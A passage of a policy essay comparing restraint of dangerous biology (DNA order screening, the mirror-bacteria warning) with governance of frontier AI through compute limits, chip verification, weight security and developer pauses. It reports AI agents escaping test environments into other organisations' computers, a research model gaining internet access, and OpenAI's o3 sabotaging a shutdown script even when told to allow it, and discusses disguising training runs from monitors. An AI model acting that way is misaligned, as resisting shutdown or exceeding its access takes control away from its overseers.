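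Re-creating an extinct virus is now one of the seven outcomes in the American policy, but the policy would not have stopped Evans's experiment, which a Canadian university ran with a company's money. Canadian law already required a licence for dangerous pathogens regardless of who funded the work. But the licence mainly concerns how safely a laboratory handles a pathogen, and Evans's team was competent. To prevent a case like this, a regulator has to ask whether the experiment should happen at all.

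### DNA orders as a partial chokepoint

Evans's team had to buy its DNA from a supplier, and suppliers can check what they sell. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these checks back to the poliovirus synthesis. By the mid-2000s private developers had written software that compared orders with the genes of dangerous organisms, and DNA companies used it voluntarily. In 2024 the government required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from companies that screen orders, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace that framework.

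The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) considers it a real improvement. Recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems, so the government will no longer rely on the companies' assurances. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

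Privately funded buyers are outside this policy too. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes three American specialists who welcome the policy but see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about very short sequences and about orders split among several suppliers, since each part may look harmless. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older benchtop machines are already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its whole genome. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the standards institute will get enough money for its new duties.

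Screening works far better if suppliers report the orders they refuse. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent screen and nine in ten of those catch a particular order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 28 per cent chance of getting the order filled. If refusals have no consequences, a buyer who tries five suppliers has about an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first refusal leads to an investigation that stops the buyer, the chance stays at 28 per cent.

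That calculation assumes that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers are careless, so Monrad and colleagues want policies that keep buyers uncertain. A 28 per cent chance is still much too high for something that could start a pandemic, so screening can't be the only barrier. Screening wouldn't have stopped the horsepox project, because Evans was a legitimate customer with a stated purpose.

Many American DNA companies want the law to require every supplier to screen. Their leaders signed an open letter for compulsory screening in June 2026, together with Nobel laureates, security specialists and the heads of several AI companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A universal rule would keep careless competitors from gaining an advantage by avoiding the costs of screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would impose such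 a rule. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers might also screen to keep selling to American customers, which could spread the practice without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues published a warning in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The group included 38 scientists, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. They also published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds when they analysed the danger.

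Many biological molecules have a handedness, like a glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Its chemistry would work much like an ordinary bacterium's, but its molecules would fit poorly with those of other living things.

Adamala and her colleagues think several stages of an immune response could fail against mirror bacteria. The body first detects many bacteria when receptors on its cells bind to common bacterial molecules, and mirror versions of those molecules might not fit. Enzymes then cut the bacteria's proteins into fragments, which immune cells display to one another so that the body can produce effective antibodies. These enzymes work badly on mirror proteins. An infected person might therefore resemble someone born with severe immune deficiencies,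 in whom usually harmless bacteria can be fatal. Animals and plants could be vulnerable for similar reasons.

In the wild, viruses and predatory microbes keep bacterial numbers down. The viruses reproduce by using a bacterium's machinery, which in a mirror bacterium would have the wrong handedness for them. Predators might swallow mirror bacteria but have trouble digesting them. Mirror bacteria would be at a disadvantage because many nutrients would also have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness. If a hardy strain grew even slowly and nothing ate it, it could spread through soil and water. Nobody has a method for removing a bacterium from an ecosystem.

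The group estimated that the capability was at least ten years away and would take major technical advances and a lot of money. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, gives a range of ten to 30 years. Adamala and her colleagues asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts. They did not ask for a halt to research on mirror molecules, some of which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and seldom reacts against them.

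### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so every claim about its behaviour is an inference from experiments on molecules. British government science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect cells. This is a good objection to the more sensational predictions, but a weaker one to the main concern, because some bacteria cause fatal infections without entering cells, by growing in blood or between cells. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board still considered a catastrophe possible in some scenarios.

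Other critics think the warning came too early. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared restrictions to banning the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime thirty years later. Ting Zhu of Westlake University, whose laboratory makes large mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a mirror organism is too remote a prospect to justify stopping research on mirror molecules. The transistor comparison is weak if the ban covers only the organism. Banning the transistor would have given up decades of useful computing to prevent cybercrime, most of which people can recover from, whereas few of the benefits of mirror biology require a living mirror cell.

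Zhu's concern about useful research is harder to answer, because the same tools could serve both purposes. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, has said that nearly everyone agrees that creating mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". But Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing it is proving harder than this agreement suggests, because scientists must decide where on the path towards a mirror cell to stop. Specialists discussed the subject again at a conference in Singapore in September 2026. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research.

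Delaying the creation of mirror organisms would sacrifice little. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without an organism, so the main loss would be a possibly cheaper way to produce them. In the meantime, scientists can test how immune cells and digestive enzymes respond to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. Such tests are more likely to confirm the danger than to rule it out. A mirror protein that provoked no immune response would be strong evidence of danger, but even if it did provoke one, a whole mirror bacterium might still escape control in soil or in some other species. Supporters of a moratorium on mirror organisms should therefore acknowledge that it would probably last for decades.

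### Restraining a field with no product

No company sells products that depend on mirror organisms, no patients are waiting for such products, and no army has planned around them. The scientists who gave up the goal of creating mirror life lost a long-term ambition, but most could use their skills on related work. In 2012, by contrast, Fouchier and Kawaoka already had viruses, papers and careers that depended on continuing their research. Many of the people who might have competed to create mirror life first instead signed the warning, which removed much of the competition for credit.

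Governments also have little to gain from creating mirror bacteria. If Adamala and her colleagues are right, a country that released one could not protect its own people or crops. An accident would be so harmful compared with the possible benefit that a government should stop the research even if its rivals continue.

That conclusion depends on governments believing the warning. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a report in which RAND expects some people to continue because they doubt the danger, think they can contain it, or imagine they could control such an organism as a weapon. RAND recommends that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, because an agreement among allies alone could start the competition it was meant to avoid. RAND considers secrecy pointless because the materials and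 skills already exist in many countries.

| Feature | Altered pathogens | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Partial. Suppliers can screen DNA, but many pathogens exist in nature and in freezers. | Partial. Suppliers could monitor large orders of mirror-image building blocks, though drug researchers buy them too. |
| Visible facilities | The buildings are often known, but not the experiments inside them. | No. An ordinary laboratory would look the same. |
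| Distinguishability | Low. Vaccine research uses the same viruses and equipment. | High for a living cell, low for its parts. |
| Few capable actors | No. Many laboratories have the skills. | Yes for now, and perhaps nobody could do it alone. |
| High cost | No. | Yes for now, but the cost will probably fall. |
| Slow breakout | No. | Yes today, much less so once someone has made the main parts. |
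| Shared interest in restraint | Partial. Everyone fears a pandemic, but governments also want vaccines and defences. | Strong, if governments accept the warning. |

Ordinary DNA screening would do little to help enforce a ban on mirror life. It checks orders for genes from known pathogens, but a mirror bacterium would be dangerous because of the handedness of its molecules, even if it copied a harmless species. Suppliers would instead have to watch for unusual purchases of mirror-image materials. Few people need these in large amounts, so asking buyers how they plan to use them would inconvenience fewer customers than asking about DNA orders.

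The time available for enforcement depends on where the ban begins. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make large mirror proteins for drug research, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to making a mirror cell. If governments prohibit only the finished organism, a laboratory could lawfully collect every part and then complete the work before anyone could respond. Prohibiting the ribosome as well would deny chemists one of the tools they most want. Licensing mirror ribosomes, with outside review of each project, would keep some of the research benefit and give others a chance to notice what a laboratory was assembling. Governments could agree on such a licence more easily before companies have built products around the ribosome.

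## Applying the tests to frontier AI

Companies and armed forces already use AI, whereas nobody depends on mirror bacteria. Several developers are also competing to build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. A developer trains such a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights until it performs well. The developer then tests the model and either sells access to it or publishes the weights. A regulator could restrict any of these stages, so it needs to know which are reversible.

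### Which steps are irreversible

Publishing a training method is irreversible because readers keep their copies, as they do with a method for altering a virus. But it isn't necessarily dangerous, because using the method also requires a large data centre, much as building a bomb from a design requires uranium. This protection weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

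Releasing model weights is the clearest irreversible step in AI. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester notes that nobody can recall or repair released weights, and that people can remove or forge the records of where a model came from. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, usually with less than 1 per cent of the original computation, and so may be able to remove its developer's safeguards. Theft has the same effect as publication. The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, which may help a company notice a thief copying them, but the company can't get them back once they have been copied. Most of the disagreement is about how much harm a particular model would do, and whether withholding it achieves much when a rival is about to release a similar one.

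Losing control of a system would mean that it kept acting against its developer's wishes and nobody could stop it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' computers. Containment failed, but not irreversibly, because people could still stop the agents once they noticed them. An escape would become irreversible if a system copied its weights to computers that its developer couldn't find or reach.

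Experts disagree about how likely that is, and experiments on whether models resist being switched off are suggestive but artificial. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a May 2025 experiment by Palisade Research. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nobody has built such a system, so present evidence can neither confirm nor rule out his prediction.

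Whether people could become unable to do without AI is also disputed, and there may be no single moment when someone could refuse. An organisation might gradually give up old skills and equipment until it couldn't work without the system. Wang warns against a "handover" of society to AI, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Neither measures how close anyone is to that point. Acemoglu and Lensman modelled sectors that couldn't switch back from a new technology, but they had to assume how many there would be.

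Dependence on AI would often be reversible, since a hospital or an army could retrain its staff over several years. A limit on research would do little to prevent such dependence, but rules on use would do more, such as a requirement that hospitals regularly practise working without the system.

### Compute and bomb material

A regulator who wants to act before dangerous weights exist has to restrict training, and training needs compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early statement of the case for using compute as a chokepoint. They argue that it has three useful properties:

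- Governments can detect it, because large-scale training often requires thousands of chips in a data centre that consumes a lot of power.
- Suppliers can deny it to people, because chips are physical objects. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.
- Regulators can measure it and check the figures that companies report.

A few companies also dominate the main steps in making AI chips. In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips. Sastry and colleagues think governments could use this concentration to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence which systems they build, and when. AI chips are only partly comparable to bomb material.

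| | Bomb material | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Several countries | A few companies, for the most advanced chips |
| What gives it away | Radiation and isotope traces | Power use and heat at large sites, but nothing comparable for a single chip |
| Other uses | Mainly reactors | Almost any large computing task |
| Amount needed | Limited by physics | Falls as training methods improve |
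| Making a second copy of the product | Takes about as much material again | Takes only storage for the weights |

Border guards can detect plutonium by its radiation, but a box of AI chips gives off no such signal. A large data centre is easier to find, because it draws a lot of power and shows up on infrared images. It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, since climate simulations can use as much power as AI training.

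Software can help to distinguish AI training from other computing jobs. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to disguise their work. Even 95 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 large computing jobs are secret training runs, and the software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would flag 9 or 10 of the secret runs and about 50 harmless jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false.

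Even a perfect count of the computation used to train a model wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, but experts have no accepted method of detecting harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Any limit on compute therefore uses the amount of computation as a proxy for danger. The European Union, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

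Such a limit goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ after five years to cover the same ability, and many more organisations could afford that much computation. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one, or improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training.

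A developer could also hide a training run by splitting it up. According to a calculation that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up as frontier models grow.

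The difference in copying matters most for irreversible harm. Controls on bomb material still help after the first failure because each new bomb needs more material, but a developer needs the compute for training only once. Limits on compute can therefore restrict the making of a frontier model, but they are poor at containing it afterwards. They could slow its widespread use, since running many copies also takes chips, but they couldn't stop a group that needed only a few copies.

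### How far verification could go

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers whether governments could verify limits on large-scale training by checking the chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties could become manageable. Baker calls a difficulty manageable if governments adopted a nuclear verification system that worked despite a similar or greater difficulty.

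Companies and governments would worry that inspectors might steal data or software, but nearly all countries have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker's rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear non-proliferation, provided that the rules covered only large data centres and that ordinary chips could not be used to evade them. Inspecting AI chips has no legal precedent, but the strongest nuclear inspection systems all developed from weaker ones.

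Baker therefore recommends that engineers develop an affordable way to check chips without exposing what is on them, and that governments soon set up a modest inspection system whose powers they can expand if they later want stricter limits.

The nuclear record is better than its critics often suggest. Baker finds that the strongest systems for non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans have had no known major failures. This evidence is limited, because there were only a few known attempts at serious violations, and undetected violations wouldn't be in the record. Baker also considers each difficulty separately. Nuclear inspectors managed each one in at least one case, but an AI treaty might have to overcome them all at once.

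Ansari makes the engineering side of this more concrete by rating 20 hardware measures, some of them in more than one version.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use, export controls, physical inspections |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, a register of advanced chips, software that estimates where a chip is |
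| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

The location software relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. According to one estimate, a few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years.

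Physical inspection is ready for use, but most of the other measures that an international treaty would need are among the least developed. On-chip counters, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If work started at the end of 2026, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing may become too widespread for governments to impose such measures between about 2032 and 2036. These readiness ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, but they suggest that a government that might want a treaty in the 2030s should fund the engineering now.

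Ansari thinks chips don't have to be completely tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, like the broken seals IAEA inspectors look for. That evidence would help detect a government that modified thousands of chips, but it wouldn't undo any training the government had already done.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that anyone can solve these problems separately. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismology couldn't settle the disagreement, because each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

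Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor these runs. Each government would worry that its records might also reveal how quickly it could mobilise its computing power, or which sites did military work, so it would want to share less, which would leave its rival less sure that it was complying. Better analysis, probably by AI, could reduce this doubt, but it could also extract more secrets from the same records, even years later. Political opponents at home would use any remaining doubt to demand stricter inspections, which would increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement less likely.

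This goes further than Coe and Vaynman's conflict between openness and security, because the conflict may get worse as the technology improves. But that isn't inevitable. The sensor at the gate of a Soviet missile plant worked because inspectors could use it to answer one question and learn little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to work the same way, with records that show the inspected side what the monitors collected and kept. He admits he is only conjecturing that this could work against a hostile state, and recommends that both sides test methods jointly before they negotiate. Seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

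Timing is just as important. Daley points out that governments that detect a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model learn what happened, but too late to prevent it. If governments had a 20 per cent chance of detecting a secret run each month and needed one month to respond, they would stop about 49 per cent of runs that took four months, but only 20 per cent of runs that took two. More efficient training shortens runs, which makes a limit harder to enforce even if the monitoring stays equally good.

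The seven features of an enforceable restriction give very different answers before and after a model's weights spread.

| Feature | Training a frontier model | Copying one whose weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Yes for now, in advanced chips | No |
| Visible facilities | Mostly, though not the work inside them | No |
| Distinguishability | Low. The same chips do other work. | Low. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email. |
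| Few capable actors | Yes, at present | No |
| High cost | Yes, though it falls for any given ability | No |
| Slow breakout | Weeks or months | No |
| Shared interest in restraint | Partial. Rivals fear accidents but also want to lead. | Partial. Some developers gain from releasing weights. |

### What developers did on their own in 2026

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design regulations. Until binding rules exist, any restraint has to come from developers, and some tried to restrain themselves in 2026.

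OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to one of the summer's incidents and to early evidence that an unreleased model might have reached the level of hacking ability OpenAI classes as critical. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* dates the company's announcement of it to 23 October.

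Unlike many proposed moratoriums, the September pause addressed a question that OpenAI could test. The company tried to break out of its own research environments, repaired the weaknesses it found, and then resumed. But it also chose the question, judged the answer and decided when to restart. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review, and said in October that they hadn't verified the repairs. An 11-day halt also does little to reduce a developer's lead, so it isn't evidence that the company would stop for a year.

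In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The promise no longer applied if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That summer, it still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its behaviour fits Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which each competitor would stop if it were confident the others would too. A company may pause briefly to repair its own systems, but it has little reason to accept a long delay that could let its rivals overtake it.

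Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar distinction in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which is the only one a company can carry out alone. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had even less power to bind anyone, since employees can object or resign but can't control what a rival does.

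### An accord without enforcement

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and assign a board committee to review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding".

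The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date.

These checks could correct a developer's bias in judging its own work. They do less to counter the unilateralist's curse, because none of the four layers limits what a company may build, and each board still decides for itself. If each of the six boards had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous release, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one would do so. The accord also doesn't appear to cover developers that haven't signed it.

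Existing law may put some pressure on AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised an audit and didn't carry it out might face a similar investigation. But such cases usually come after the harm, which is too late if a model's weights have already spread.

### Talks between the United States and China

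The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit later that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different terms, "super intelligence" for the American side and "AI" for the Chinese, and neither side's statement sets any limits.

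US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the US and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He later said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this.

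An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country shut down a hospital in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones to share. Those reporting rules would also help with any later restriction. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. He believes China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up.

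The talks are evidence that both governments fear accidents, which the Soviet Union and the United States had less reason to fear when they discussed the Baruch Plan, but they aren't evidence that either government would slow down. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### The case against slowing down

The best arguments against slowing down don't depend on AI being safe. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it leads to deaths, just as delaying a good drug does. Chips and methods would also keep improving during a pause on training, so the first model trained afterward might be a much bigger advance than the last one, and people would have less experience of the steps in between.

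Capable models are also useful for defence. Dodge and Hochberg mention that in April 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the company gave selected defenders access first. If careful developers slow down and others don't, defenders have less time to repair such flaws before attackers can find them.

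Dodge and Hochberg's main argument is that Beijing favours international limits because it is behind in several areas, would gain if others slowed down, and intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could let its own companies ignore it. They offer little direct evidence of China's intentions, but the concern about unequal enforcement is reasonable for any agreement without good inspections. A limit that only one side obeyed might change who first built a dangerous system without stopping it from being built.

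They also consider it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and plan a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They would rather deny chips, equipment and expertise to China and its allies, and have the United States go as quickly as possible. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section that contains the counting argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.)

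The objection is strong against any treaty that tries to verify what a model is for, but much weaker against a limit on large training runs, because their own policy requires governments to know where the chips are. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. These are problems for export controls as much as for a treaty, and a chip register or better checks on cloud customers would help enforce both.

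Their case for speed also assumes that whoever builds the most capable system can control it. If an accident could harm every country, building the system first does not protect a country from it. Dodge and Hochberg take the shutdown experiments as a sign that controlling the spread of the most advanced systems is "incredibly important", which is hard to reconcile with developing them as fast as possible.

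The argument that the United States should stay ahead of China does not support releasing the weights of the most capable models. A country that publishes those weights, or lets someone steal them, gives its rivals the trained model without the cost of training it. Someone who makes this argument therefore has a strong reason to accept strict security for the weights and an outside review before any release, even if they oppose every limit on training.
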